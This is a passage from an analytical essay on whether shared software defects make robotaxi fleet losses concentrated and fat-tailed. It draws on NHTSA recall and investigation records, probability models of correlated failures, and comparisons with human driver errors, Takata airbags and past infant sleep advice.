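Federal investigators are examining Tesla's more ambitious system, Full Self-Driving, which despite its name is still driver assistance, for both kinds of defect. NHTSA's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), lists 62 complaints, 14 crash reports required by a standing order, and 4 media reports that might be relevant. They allege that cars drove into intersections against red lights, entered opposing lanes, or went straight from turn-only lanes. NHTSA also asked whether the system's warnings are accurate, conspicuous and early enough for a driver to intervene.

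At the time of that December 2025 letter, the inquiry was a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage of a defect investigation. NHTSA had described an alleged defect but had not determined that it existed. A separate investigation, which the agency opened in October 2024, concerns crashes in poor visibility, such as sun glare and fog. One of those crashes killed a pedestrian.

In its December 2025 letter, NHTSA demands much of the information missing from the Waymo reports. Tesla must identify the software version involved in each incident, which would help show whether the failures share one defect or come from several. For each crash, it must assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened and provide a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. It must also report monthly mileage with the system engaged and with it off. NHTSA could use those figures to calculate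 a failure rate, which no one can do from a list of complaints. If Tesla doesn't intend to file a recall, it must explain why.

### What recall figures leave out

Headlines usually lead with the number of vehicles recalled, which measures how many cars carry a defect, not how many incidents it caused. The flood recall covers 3,791 cars and followed one incident, while the gate recall covers fewer than a third as many and followed sixteen collisions. Adding up the numbers also counts most of Waymo's cars several times, because they have been through several recalls. The company's eight recalls total 22,033 vehicles, about five times its fleet.

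The incidents did little harm. Across the eight recalls, Waymo's cars had about 58 known incidents, including 20 collisions. None of the available accounts mentions an injury, although those of the hand-signal crash don't rule one out. By contrast, Waymo's published rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, which includes crashes that other drivers caused, implies roughly 180 injury crashes over its 271 million driverless miles. Judging by these filings, recalled defects account for almost none of the injuries in crashes involving Waymo's cars so far.

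This record is poor evidence that shared defects are already doing great damage, but it also gives little reassurance about rare catastrophes. A car that drives past a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, but whether a child is crossing has little to do with the software. Defects that have so far caused only citations and dented gates could have caused deaths with slightly worse luck, and eight recalls are too few to estimate how often such defects would kill someone.

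Serious crashes can also occur without a recall. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA recorded one injury and opened an investigation that covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The table above omits this crash because one collision doesn't establish a defect, let alone one that every copy shares.

What appears in the recall record depends heavily on the company and the regulator. A manufacturer has five working days to file after it determines that it has a safety defect, so most of the delay comes before that decision. Of the 62 days between the first construction-zone event and the filing, 58 passed before Waymo's Safety Board made its decision. In five of the eight cases, Waymo had updated every affected car before it filed, so a recall's date may be well after the period of danger.

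The gate recall took the longest. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo says it had already identified such collisions as an area for improvement and was working on software updates when NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024. The agency knew of seven collisions, and Waymo told it about nine more. Waymo finished updating its cars in December 2024 but didn't decide on a recall until May 2025, after discussions with NHTSA about how to compare the risks. Without the investigation, the public might never have learned that these sixteen collisions had anything in common.

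Even the towed-vehicle recall, which concerned two light collisions, took some negotiation. According to Waymo (2024), the company told NHTSA about the collisions within four days, then had four more conversations with the agency's staff before concluding that a recall report was appropriate. A company that reports promptly and has a low threshold for recalls will look worse in the statistics than one that doesn't report problems. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA on the San Francisco crash omitted that its car had dragged the woman, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

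Finally, a recall requires a safety defect in the legal sense, and some shared failures don't obviously qualify. None of the eight recalls addresses the clearest example so far of many Waymo cars failing together, the 1,593 prolonged stops during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025.

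## How shared defects produce fat-tailed losses

The recall record can't settle premise 2, that shared defects make losses concentrated and fat-tailed, because a fleet may run for years before anything triggers its worst defect. Probability theory can at least show how much sharing defects matters and why little can be inferred from a clean record.

### The variance of a fleet's failures

Take a fleet of N copies, each of which fails with probability p in a given year. The average number of failures is Np, whether or not the copies tend to fail together. Dependence changes the variance, which is the average squared distance from that mean. If every pair of copies has correlation r, the variance of the total number of failures is

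Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r].

A single copy, counted as 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't, has variance p(1 − p). The variances of N independent copies add up to Np(1 − p), the term outside the brackets. The factor in brackets accounts for dependence. Each copy forms a pair with N − 1 others, and each pairing adds r times the variance of one copy. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the fleet's size, so in a large fleet the pairs contribute most of the variance even if r is small.

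If r is 0, the copies are uncorrelated, and if r is 1, either all of them fail or none do. Once one copy has failed, the probability that another particular copy fails in the same year rises from p to p + r(1 − p). If p and r are both 0.001, for example, one car's crash raises another car's chance of crashing from one in 1,000 to about two in 1,000.

Nobody could detect such a weak correlation by studying pairs of cars, but in a fleet of 10,000 it multiplies the variance of the yearly crash total by 11. If half of those cars drive in Phoenix and half in Atlanta, the two cities' yearly crash totals have a correlation of 0.83. Cooke, Kousky and Joe (2010) describe in *Micro Correlations and Tail Dependence* how adding up many losses amplifies small correlations between them, and they observe this effect in American flood damage claims.

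### Two fleets with the same average

Fleet A has 10,000 vehicles, and each has an independent 0.001 probability of crashing in a year. It averages 10 crashes a year, with a standard deviation of about 3.2.

Fleet B is a more exact version of the earlier fleet with one terrible year in a hundred. It also has 10,000 vehicles. Each year there is a 1 percent chance that all the vehicles share a defect that gives each one a 10 percent probability of crashing. In all other years there are no crashes. A vehicle's overall probability of crashing in a given year is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so Fleet B also averages 10 crashes a year.

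The probability that two particular vehicles in Fleet B both crash in the same year is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, a hundred times higher than in Fleet A. The correlation is therefore

r = (0.0001 − 0.001²) / (0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 0.099,

and the multiplier in the brackets is about 992.

| In one year | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of crashes | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3.2 | 99.5 |
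| Chance of no crashes | 1 in 22,000 | 99% |
| Chance of 30 or more | 1 in 4 million | 1% |
| Chance of 500 or more | Less than 1 in 10⁶⁰⁰ | 1% |

Fleet A will not have 500 crashes in a year on any realistic timescale. Fleet B will exceed that number about once a century, because a year with the defect brings about 1,000 crashes, give or take about 30. But Fleet B has a 90 percent chance of having no crashes in its first ten years, which would make it look much safer than Fleet A.

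Even knowing the standard deviation wouldn't help much. A bell curve with Fleet B's mean and standard deviation would put the chance of 500 crashes at about one in two million, but the actual chance is one in a hundred.

### Correlation as uncertainty about the design

In a year with the defect, each vehicle in Fleet B crashes or doesn't, independently of the rest. Their crashes are correlated only because nobody knows in advance whether a given year will have the defect.

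Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, explains this with two emergency cooling pumps of the same type. In any given set of conditions, the pumps fail independently. But some conditions are harsher than others, so if one pump has failed, the conditions are probably harsh and the other pump is more likely to fail too. Let Θ be the failure probability that both pumps share, which varies with the conditions and has average p. Then

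P(both fail) = p² + Var(Θ), and therefore r = Var(Θ) / [p(1 − p)].

If Θ never varies, r is 0. If Θ is always either 0 or 1, then r is 1 and the second pump is useless as a backup. In Littlewood's example, the unknown is the pumps' surroundings, but the same algebra applies when the unknown is the quality of the software in every car.

This matters most for defects with scattered triggers. If engineers knew exactly how often the software fails, they would learn almost nothing from one car's crash about whether another car will crash, because failures are nearly independent for a given design. In practice, they might not know whether the software fails once or ten times per million miles, but the rate is the same for every car. The failures are correlated from the engineers' point of view because they are uncertain about a design that all the cars share.

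Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, treat a piece of software's failure probability as a single unknown number that an assessor has prior beliefs about and learns about from testing. They also explain why failures might cluster even if the design is known. A sudden change in driving conditions can cause a car to make several mistakes in a row, and the inputs that make software fail often lie close together, so a system that meets one may meet more. Waymo's construction-zone errors clustered similarly, with twelve happening on two days. It is therefore reasonable to assume that failures are nearly independent when the hazard is a utility pole in an alley, but not when it is a closed freeway lane.

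Nuclear engineers face a similar problem when they estimate the failure rates of two pumps from the same data, because an error in the estimate affects both. EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, calls this the state-of-knowledge correlation. Wilson and Hunt (2000) argue that the usual way of handling it is too conservative and that treating the data as uncorrelated is more realistic. That may be right for pumps, which are separate physical objects and can have somewhat different failure rates, but it is harder to defend for software, where every copy has the same code.

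How much reassurance a clean record gives depends on the source of Fleet B's 1 percent chance:

- If every year brings a new software release with its own 1 percent chance of containing the defect, ten good years don't make the eleventh any safer.
- If the software never changes and the 1 percent expresses doubt about whether it has the defect, a quiet week nearly settles the question, because a defective fleet would have about 19 crashes a week.
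- If the defect is certainly there but its trigger occurs only in one year out of a hundred, a long quiet period again proves little. The mismatch in CrowdStrike's program was harmless for months in this way.

A larger fleet averages out the luck of individual vehicles, but not an uncertainty that they all share. With the same probabilities as before and different numbers of vehicles, the standard deviations are:

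| Vehicles | Average crashes per year | Standard deviation, independent | Standard deviation, shared defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 99.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 9,950 |

In the independent fleet, the standard deviation falls from about a third of the average at 10,000 vehicles to about 3 percent at a million. In the fleet with the shared defect, the standard deviation is about ten times the average at every fleet size.

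### Expected shortfall

Since neither the average nor the standard deviation describes a terrible year well, financial regulators and risk analysts often use expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. To calculate it for the worst 5 percent of years, rank all possible years by their losses, keep the worst twentieth and take the average. Formally, for a level τ such as 0.95,

ES = 1/(1 − τ) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from τ to 1.

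VaR(u), or value at risk, is the loss that the fleet stays at or below with probability u. Value at risk on its own can be badly misleading about shared defects. At the 95 percent level it is 15 crashes for Fleet A and zero for Fleet B, because Fleet B has no crashes in 99 years out of 100. Expected shortfall includes the terrible year:

| Average crashes in | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| All years | 10 | 10 |
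| The worst 5% of years | 17 | 200 |
| The worst 1% of years | 19 | 1,000 |

Banks and insurers use measures of this kind to decide how much capital to hold against rare losses. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply expected shortfall to fleets of AI agents built on the same underlying model. In their simplest case, each agent has ordinary losses that are independent of the others' and average μ. There is also a probability q of a common shock, such as a bad model update, which costs each agent an average of M. If q is no greater than 1 − τ, then as the fleet grows the expected shortfall per agent approaches

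Mq/(1 − τ) + μ.

This limit does not depend on the number of agents. For Fleet B, with M = 0.1 crashes per vehicle, q = 0.01 and no ordinary crashes, the formula gives 0.02 crashes per vehicle in the worst 5 percent of years, or 200 for the whole fleet, as in the table.

In Nagaraj and Lee's example, ordinary losses average 0.15 units per agent, and there is a 3 percent chance of a shock that adds one unit to each agent's loss. The average loss is 0.18 units per agent, but the average over the worst 5 percent of cases is 0.75, regardless of fleet size. Without the shock, the average over the worst 5 percent would fall towards 0.15 as the fleet grew. A simulation with up to 2,048 agents matched the formula to within half a percent.

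The two authors, economists at the Federal Reserve writing in a personal capacity, describe the paper as preliminary. They chose its numbers to illustrate the mathematics and did not estimate them from data. The result shows that a floor exists if there is a common shock, but not how high the floor is for any real fleet. The height depends on how likely the shock is and how much it harms each copy, and nobody has measured either quantity.

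### Correlated losses and fat tails

Losses can be correlated without being fat-tailed. Suppose every vehicle in a fleet of 10,000 has a crash probability of 0.0005 in a year of good weather and 0.0015 in a year of bad weather, and both kinds of year are equally likely. Crashes are correlated because all the vehicles share the same weather, but the fleet has only about 5 crashes in a good year and 15 in a bad one, and 500 is virtually impossible.

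Two fleets can also have the same correlation but different tails. Fleet B's shared crash probability is either zero or 10 percent. A third fleet could have the same average and correlation, but a shared probability that can take any value and follows a smooth beta distribution. Its chance of 500 or more crashes in a year would be about 0.6 percent, somewhat lower than Fleet B's. But it would have about a one in 2,000 chance of at least 2,000 crashes, which is practically impossible in Fleet B. An estimate of r therefore gives the variance but doesn't show how large the worst losses could be.

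*The Unholy Trinity* (2009) accordingly treats small widespread correlations, fat tails and tail dependence (the tendency of extreme losses to occur together) as separate problems. Cooke notes in *Tail Risk* (2011) that mathematicians have at least three definitions of a fat tail. The weakest requires only that a distribution be leptokurtic, which roughly means that extreme values contribute more than they would in a bell curve with the same variance. Fleet B easily meets this definition, with a kurtosis of about 98, compared with 3 for a bell curve.

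The stricter definitions of a fat tail require it to extend indefinitely and shrink slowly, so that a loss far larger than any before it is always possible. Analysts often use such distributions for flood damage, crop losses and hospital bills, which are among the examples in RFF's *Fat-Tailed Distributions*. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles can't have more than 10,000 crashed vehicles, so its losses are fat-tailed only in the looser sense that extreme years are far more likely than they would be if vehicles failed independently.

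How bad the worst year can be depends on how many copies the trigger reaches, how long they keep running with the defect, and how much harm each failure does. The San Francisco power cut reached hundreds of Waymo's cars and did little harm per car, while the Cruise crash involved one car and did severe harm. Harm per failure can have a long tail, since a car might hit an empty parked van or a crowded bus stop, but this is equally true of cars that people drive.

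When triggers are scattered over time, the number of crashes can depend heavily on how long the defective software runs. If Fleet B's crashes come evenly through the year and the company disables the software after a week, the terrible year has about 19 crashes instead of 1,000. Fleet A has a year that bad by chance about once in 140 years.

When failures spread between agents, a modest change in how readily they spread can turn a local fault into a fleet-wide one. Nagaraj and Lee model a large network in which each compromised agent passes the problem on to β others on average. If β is 0.9, an outbreak that starts with one agent ends after reaching about ten on average, however large the fleet. If β is above 1, a large outbreak becomes possible and reaches a share S of the fleet, where S = 1 − e^(−βS). S is about 31 percent for β = 1.2 and 80 percent for β = 2.

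### The "second hump" in injury claims

In *Connected and autonomous vehicle injury loss events*, insurance researchers Shannon, Jannusch and colleagues (2021) suggest another way automation could change the distribution of losses. Most of the Irish injury claims they start from are small, and about 5 percent exceed €100,000. A graph of the claims by size has one peak near zero and a long thin tail. They propose that as automated cars become common, a second peak, or "hump", could appear among the large claims.

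In four scenarios, with 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent fewer collisions that cause injury, the share of claims above €100,000 could reach 10 to 40 percent. Automated cars would prevent many minor collisions, so severe ones would make up a larger share of the rest. Shared robotaxis might raise average occupancy from 1.3 to 3, so one crash could injure more people. Repairs would cost more, and manufacturers' liability might raise compensation. Total losses would be about 10 percent higher than today with 20 percent fewer collisions, and about 40 percent lower with 80 percent fewer.

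Some of the hump would appear simply because automation prevents small claims. Of 100 claims today, about 5 are large. If automation prevented 80 of the small ones and none of the large ones, a quarter of the remaining 20 would be large, although nobody would be worse off. For the large share to reach 40 percent, 8 of those 20 would have to be large, so some crashes would have to become more expensive than they are now.

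The second hump is a hypothetical scenario. Shannon and colleagues say they don't try to estimate how likely it is, and they drew the curves by choosing the parameters of two overlapping gamma distributions, a standard family of curves for claim sizes. If anything, the early evidence from Waymo weighs against this scenario, since severe crashes make up a smaller share of its injury crashes than of human drivers'. But that comparison is based on very few severe crashes, and injury severity is an imperfect guide to the cost of a claim.

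The hump is also unrelated to shared defects. Shannon and colleagues model the size of individual claims and deliberately exclude events that cause many claims at once, such as a hailstorm. A second hump could appear even if every car had different software and all crashes were independent. Conversely, Fleet B's terrible year could consist of 1,000 small claims, each far below €100,000.

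## Whether human errors are independent

Premise 3, that human errors are largely independent, is false if taken literally. Drivers face the same weather, holidays, roads and phone distractions, and their crashes cluster more than independent events would. However, the argument for a stricter standard may require only the weaker premise that people's errors depend on each other much less than the errors of identical software do.

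### Holidays, rain and phones

Farmer and Williams report in *Temporal factors in motor vehicle crash deaths* that July 4 averaged 161 road deaths in the United States from 1986 to 2002, compared with 117 on an average day. Alcohol is part of the reason. On July 4, 41 percent of the deaths involved high blood alcohol, compared with 31 percent on the days a week before and after. On January 1 the figure was 51 percent, and almost half of the deaths occurred between midnight and 6 a.m., when the roads are usually quiet.

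The rise in traffic deaths on July 4 has barely changed. IIHS's *Summer road trips mean more traffic deaths* (2017) gives an average of 141 deaths on July 4 for 1998 to 2014, compared with 106 on an average day. IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) gives an average of 152 for 2020 to 2024, compared with about 112. In each of the three periods, July 4 deaths were 33 to 38 percent above the daily average.

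It is less clear how much of this is due to worse driving and how much to more driving. The National Safety Council's *Independence Day Holiday Period Estimate for 2026* compares the whole holiday weekend with the weekends before and after it, and finds only 9 percent more deaths, which is not a statistically significant difference. The council knows of no national data on how many miles Americans drive on each day of the year, so extra travel could explain the entire increase. The alcohol figures are better evidence of a shared cause, since heavier traffic alone wouldn't increase the proportion of deaths that involve alcohol.

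The data on weather are more precise. *Precipitation and Fatal Motor Vehicle Crashes* (Stevens, Schreck and colleagues, 2019) matched 125,012 fatal crashes with radar records for the same time and place, excluding crashes in which police noted alcohol or other drugs. A fatal crash was 34 percent more likely during precipitation, and about two and a half times as likely when the rain or snow was heavy. *Risk of death in crashes on Ontario’s highways* cites a study of American interstates that found 5.86 crashes per million vehicle-kilometres during snowstorms and 0.41 in clear weather, a fourteenfold difference.

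But rain is local. Stevens and colleagues describe a fatal crash in Georgia that happened in the rain while the nearest weather station, several kilometres away, recorded a dry day. Only 7.7 percent of the crashes they studied happened during rain or snow, and they estimate that falling precipitation accounts for about 2 percent of the total.

A badly designed bend also causes many drivers to make errors, but only those who take that road, and usually one at a time. Phones can distract people all over the country on the same day. *Smartphones, Online Music Streaming, and Traffic Fatalities* (Patel, Worsham and colleagues, 2026) examined days when major albums came out. US traffic deaths averaged 139 on ten such days, compared with 121 on the surrounding days, according to HealthDay's *music streaming linked to rise in traffic deaths* (2026). The study can't show that the drivers who crashed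 were streaming music. *Did Taylor Swift kill a bunch of people?* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, quotes a replication in which Gaurav Sood confirms the rise in deaths but doubts the explanation. An album with 313 million streams coincided with two fewer deaths than expected, and one with 97 million coincided with 63 more.

### How much crash counts vary

If road deaths were independent and the risk were the same every day, the standard deviation of the daily count would be about the square root of its average. The United States averaged 107 road deaths a day in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024*, so the standard deviation would be about 10, and the lowest and highest daily counts of the year would be near 80 and 140. The actual counts ranged from 59 on a Tuesday in March to 161 on a Saturday in June, according to the National Safety Council's *Most Deadly Day*. The differences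 between days of the week and between months in IIHS's tables would by themselves raise the standard deviation to about 19.

A regional count gives a similar result. *High Ambient Temperatures and Risk of Motor Vehicle Crashes in Catalonia, Spain* reports an average of 64.6 injury crashes a day between mid-May and mid-October 2000, with a standard deviation of 12.3. If crashes were independent, the standard deviation would be about 8.

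We can compare these figures with those for Fleet B, the hypothetical fleet with one terrible year in a hundred. The last column below shows how much the underlying risk varies, excluding random scatter, as a percentage of its average.

| Count | Average | Standard deviation if independent | Actual standard deviation | Variation in underlying risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US road deaths per day, 2024 | 107 | 10 | About 19 | 15% |
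| Catalan injury crashes per day, summer 2000 | 65 | 8 | 12 | 14% |
| Fleet B's crashes per year | 10 | 3.2 | 99.5 | 995% |

So the risk that human drivers share varies by about 15 percent from day to day, while Fleet B's varies by about ten times its average. Fleet B is invented, and no robotaxi company has reported a year like its terrible year. But human drivers have never come close to one either. On the deadliest of the 6,209 days that Farmer and Williams studied, 252 people died, slightly more than twice the average.

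Even the 15 percent probably overstates how much people's errors depend on each other, because people drive more on some days than others. In Farmer and Williams's data, deaths per billion vehicle miles ranged only from 16.4 in March to 19.1 in October and December. In Catalonia, crashes fell noticeably on holidays.

However, severe local clusters can be hard to see in national totals. If a snowstorm multiplied the death rate by 14 across an area with 1 percent of the country's traffic, and everyone kept driving, the national total would rise by only 13 percent. Hospitals there would see a pattern much closer to Fleet B's.

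The year 2020 is harder to reconcile with the idea that dependence among human errors is local. According to IIHS, Americans drove 11 percent fewer miles than in 2019, yet 7 percent more people died in crashes. Deaths per 100 million miles rose from 1.11 to 1.34. At the 2019 rate there would have been about 32,400 deaths, give or take a few hundred, but there were 39,007. Deaths in speeding-related crashes rose by more than 1,800. However the pandemic affected driving, it affected a great many people at the same time. Still, risk rose 21 percent, and a defect that suddenly affected every copy of a program could raise it far more.

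### The Takata airbags

Cars driven by people are also mass-produced, and they carried common-mode risk long before automated driving. Takata supplied airbags whose inflators can explode when the bag deploys, spraying metal fragments at occupants. NHTSA counts about 67 million recalled airbags in the United States, in vehicles from 19 manufacturers. It has confirmed 28 deaths and lists at least 400 alleged injuries. Worldwide, manufacturers recalled more than 100 million vehicles, according to Claims Journal (2024).

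The defect was in the propellant, which breaks down after years of heat and humidity and can then burn too fast. Inflators exploded only if they had aged and a crash set off the airbag, so the failures were spread over many years and places. In software terms, this was a shared defect with scattered triggers. Buying a different make of car didn't protect drivers if both makers used the same supplier.

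Because the defect developed with age, NHTSA could have the most dangerous cars repaired first. It divided the country into three climate zones and gave priority to the oldest cars in the hottest, most humid places. Some manufacturers installed new airbags of the same faulty design as a temporary repair, and NHTSA advised owners to accept them, since a new inflator was less likely to explode than an old one. Neither measure would help much with a software defect, because software doesn't age.

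Scattered failures also take a long time to identify. The 28th death happened in Alabama in 2018, but NHTSA confirmed it only in September 2024, after Honda submitted new information. The confirmed deaths since 2009 amount to about one in 21,000 American road deaths in that period, so even the defect behind the largest recall in US history would not be noticeable in the national crash rate.

Takata's airbags show that human-driven cars can share defects too. With human drivers, though, the common-mode risk is mostly confined to the car's parts. Cars in an automated fleet also share the software that determines when to brake and where to steer.

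### Bias and noise

Human judgment can be shared too. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in their 2021 book *Noise*, distinguish bias, the average error of a group of judgments, from noise, the scatter of individual judgments around that average. If noise is measured as a standard deviation, then

mean squared error = bias² + noise².

Averaging the judgments of many independent people removes most of the noise but none of the bias. Suppose 100 people estimate a braking distance with a bias of 3 metres and a noise of 10 metres. A single estimate has a mean squared error of 9 + 100 = 109. The average of all 100 has a mean squared error of 9 + 1 = 10, nearly all of it from bias. If a program always gives the same answer to the same input, consulting 100 copies of it is no better than consulting one, because there is no noise to average out.

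A bias that drivers share can cause crashes every year without making any one year unusually bad. If everyone underestimates braking distances by the same amount every year, the result is a steady number of extra crashes. These crashes are included in the human benchmark, where they can look like an unavoidable part of driving.

One shared error of this kind became ordinary medical advice. From the mid-1950s until 1988, many baby-care books told parents to put infants to sleep on their fronts, a position now known to be a major cause of sudden infant death syndrome. The American paediatrician Benjamin Spock recommended putting babies to sleep on their backs in the 1955 edition of his bestselling guide and on their fronts in the 1956 edition. He later argued that a baby lying on its back was more likely to choke on vomit, and many authors repeated his arguments.

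Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005), in *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, reviewed 83 texts available in Britain and 40 studies of the syndrome. By 1970, two studies suggested that the odds of death were about three times as high for front sleeping as for back sleeping, although the confidence interval was wide (1.15 to 7.47). The researchers estimate that a systematic review of the evidence from 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in the UK, and at least 50,000 in Europe, the United States and Australasia. The harm recorded in Waymo's recalls is far smaller.

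The error also made itself harder to detect. In studies from before the advice changed, front sleeping roughly tripled the odds of death, but in later studies it raised them almost sevenfold. Gilbert and colleagues think this is probably because families who follow health advice tend to have a lower risk to begin with. While the books recommended front sleeping, many of the babies who slept that way came from such families, which made the position look safer than it was.

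Even so, many books did not copy the advice. They went on recommending the side or the back, so parents who happened to own one of them got better advice. One author warned in 1966 against front sleeping as an "American fashion".

### One faulty instructor

The hardest case for premise 3 is one in which people share instructions as completely as vehicles running the same software. Suppose a single instructor taught all 10,000 drivers in a town, and one of his lessons is wrong in conditions that arise about once a century. If every driver follows that lesson exactly, and it is as dangerous in those conditions as Fleet B's defect, the town has the same losses as Fleet B.

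Premise 3 would be false in this town, and any stricter standard the argument justifies for software would apply equally to the town's drivers. The argument is therefore about copied instructions in general. It applies to machines because software is copied more faithfully than almost anything people teach one another.

Real pupils don't reliably follow what they are taught. Some forget the lesson, some never believed it, and others abandon it after a near miss. If half of them ignore it and drive safely, the terrible year has about 500 crashes instead of 1,000, which is considerably better but still terrible.

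How fast errors spread makes a bigger difference. A driving instructor teaches only a few pupils at a time, so a new mistake in his lessons would take decades to reach the whole town. A software company can put the same error in every car overnight, but it can also correct the error much faster. Waymo took about two weeks to update all its driverless cars after the construction-zone errors, whereas baby-care books were still recommending front sleeping 18 years after the first good evidence against it.

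People can also anticipate many of the dangers they share. Drivers notice heavy rain, although Stevens and colleagues suggest that most don't think it increases their risk much. Police can prepare for New Year's Eve, and Farmer and Williams cite evidence that well-publicised enforcement campaigns temporarily reduce crashes. But no one could have noticed the mismatch in CrowdStrike's program just by looking around.

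So human errors are dependent, but the dependence is usually weaker than a shared software defect could create, and it is often local and tied to conditions that people can see. The weaker form of premise 3 therefore remains plausible. Automation also removes some dependence, because an automated fleet avoids some of the causes of error that people share. Alcohol-impaired driving accounted for 33 of the 107 American road deaths on an average day in 2024, and robotaxis avoid the impairment that drinking can cause in many human drivers at once on a night like New Year's Eve.

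## Whether losses that come together are worse

Premise 4 is that concentrated losses are worse than scattered losses with the same average. Suppose every crash in the two hypothetical fleets kills one person. Fleet A causes about ten deaths a year in separate crashes, while Fleet B has a 1 percent chance each year of causing about 1,000. Both average ten deaths a year, so anyone who thinks Fleet B is worse needs a reason other than the average.

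Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, call this preference catastrophe aversion. They compare distributions of deaths with the same mean and treat the more spread-out one as more catastrophic. A distribution d is more catastrophic than d′ if E[f(d)] ≤ E[f(d′)] for every concave function f. One can think of f as a score that each further death lowers by at least as much as the one before. A catastrophe-averse person prefers Fleet A, a neutral person is indifferent, and a catastrophe-accepting person prefers Fleet B.

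### The risk-neutral answer

The simplest answer is that neither fleet is worse, because each death counts the same. Someone who dies in a crash loses as much whether 999 other people die that year or nobody else does. Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, reports that many critics find catastrophe aversion irrational or even morally repugnant, because it seems to value lives differently depending on whether people die together or alone. She quotes Lichtenstein and colleagues, who think decision makers are morally obliged to save as many lives as possible.

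Aversion to losses that come together can also increase total deaths. Suppose a regulator can either eliminate Fleet B's terrible year, which saves ten lives a year on average, or prevent twelve scattered deaths a year, but not both. A sufficiently averse regulator will choose the first, and two more people will die each year on average.

Standard cost-benefit analysis treats deaths the same whether they occur together or separately. It multiplies the expected number of deaths by the value of a statistical life, for which Rheinberger and Treich cite a figure of about $8 million from the US Environmental Protection Agency. The expected deaths from each fleet are therefore valued at $80 million a year. The people at risk have no obvious reason to object, since each has the same chance of dying in either case. If they care only about that chance, they should be willing to pay the same to remove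 either risk.

It is sometimes better for deaths to come together. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective. If they each take a different plane, one of them will die and three will mourn. If they all take the same plane, there is a one in four chance that they all die, and otherwise nobody does. Each person's chance of survival is the same either way, but flying together nearly eliminates the prospect of bereavement. Yet the US President and Vice President travel separately, because losing both would do much more damage than losing one.

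The two examples differ in what is lost besides the lives. Anyone arguing for aversion to losses that come together therefore has to identify a harm that deaths cause together but would not cause separately.

### Overloaded hospitals and blocked roads

The most concrete reason that losses might be worse when they come together is that emergency services run out of capacity. Suppose, for illustration, that a city's hospitals can promptly treat 50 seriously injured people a day, and that 5 percent of patients die if treated promptly and 15 percent if they have to wait. If 1,000 people are injured on different days, about 50 die, compared with about 145 if they are all injured on the same day.

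This is a good reason to fear such a day, but it doesn't require giving concentrated deaths extra weight. A risk-neutral regulator would want to prevent the 95 additional deaths too, counting each the same as any other death. The two cases seemed equally harmful only because the comparison counted injuries and left out these deaths.

A single stalled robotaxi is a nuisance, but other drivers can usually get around it. When many stopped during the San Francisco power cut, each additional stopped car probably did more harm as the streets filled up, so multiplying the number of stops by the usual harm of one stop would understate the total.

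However, both mechanisms require failures to be close together in time and place. If Fleet B's 1,000 crashes are spread across the United States over a year, there are fewer than three a day, too few to overwhelm any hospital.

### Trust, and what an accident signals

A terrible year could also make people stop trusting automated cars. If that shifted 10 million miles of travel from Waymo's cars back to average local drivers, the company's own figures imply about 31 more injury crashes. Those crashes also belong in the total, but they come from the public's reaction, and it is debatable whether a regulator should demand extra safety to prevent people from reacting badly.

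Linnerooth-Buyer writes that some economists see behaviour that doesn't maximise the odds of survival as evidence that human rationality is limited. She replies that people's inconsistent choices about their own risks should not disqualify public concerns from influencing policy.

The public may also be responding to what an accident reveals about future risk. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) consider proposals to model the social cost of an accident with N deaths as a function of N^α. Many people believe α should be greater than 1, so that one large accident counts as worse than many small ones with the same total deaths. Slovic and his colleagues argue that no function of N is adequate, partly because accidents are signals of future trouble.

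The Wuhan stoppage illustrates their point. Police reported no injuries, so N was zero, and N^α is zero for any positive α. A social cost that depended only on deaths would therefore have been zero, yet China responded by suspending new licences for level 4 vehicles.

When a robotaxi kills someone through a mistake that nobody can explain, the public learns something about every other copy in the fleet, whereas a fatal crash caused by a person reveals little about other drivers. A strong reaction to the first such robotaxi death can therefore be reasonable, even though human drivers kill people every day.

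But this argument gives only limited support to premise 4, because the most informative accident isn't always the largest. Engineers may learn less from a coach crash that kills forty people on an icy road for well-understood reasons than from a robotaxi that kills one pedestrian on a clear afternoon. Slovic and colleagues' argument supports paying attention to informative failures of any size.

### Irreversible losses

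Every death is irreversible, so irreversibility distinguishes the two fleets only if concentrated deaths also destroy something that scattered deaths would leave intact. Cass Sunstein gives an extreme example of three hazards, each with an expected toll of 200 deaths. The first has a one in a million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has a 50 percent chance of killing 400, and the third will certainly kill 200. Sunstein would deal with the first hazard before the others, because losing about two thirds of the US population would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people.

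That is hard to dispute, since the survivors might be unable to rebuild what they had. But the argument is weak for road vehicles, because Fleet B's terrible year is nowhere near that scale. A thousand deaths is about nine days of American road deaths, which is dreadful, but a country can recover from it. A fleet of AI agents that ran a payment system or a power grid could perhaps do damage that was much harder to reverse.

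Scattered failures also leave engineers time to correct the software, but this doesn't support premise 4. Correcting the software lowers the expected number of deaths, and premise 4 compares cases where that number is the same.

### Meeting the same error everywhere

Losses can also be concentrated on particular people. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman call an automated decision system an "algorithmic leviathan" when it makes uniform judgments across much of a sector, such as hiring or lending. More than a third of the Fortune 100 companies used the same automated system to screen job candidates.

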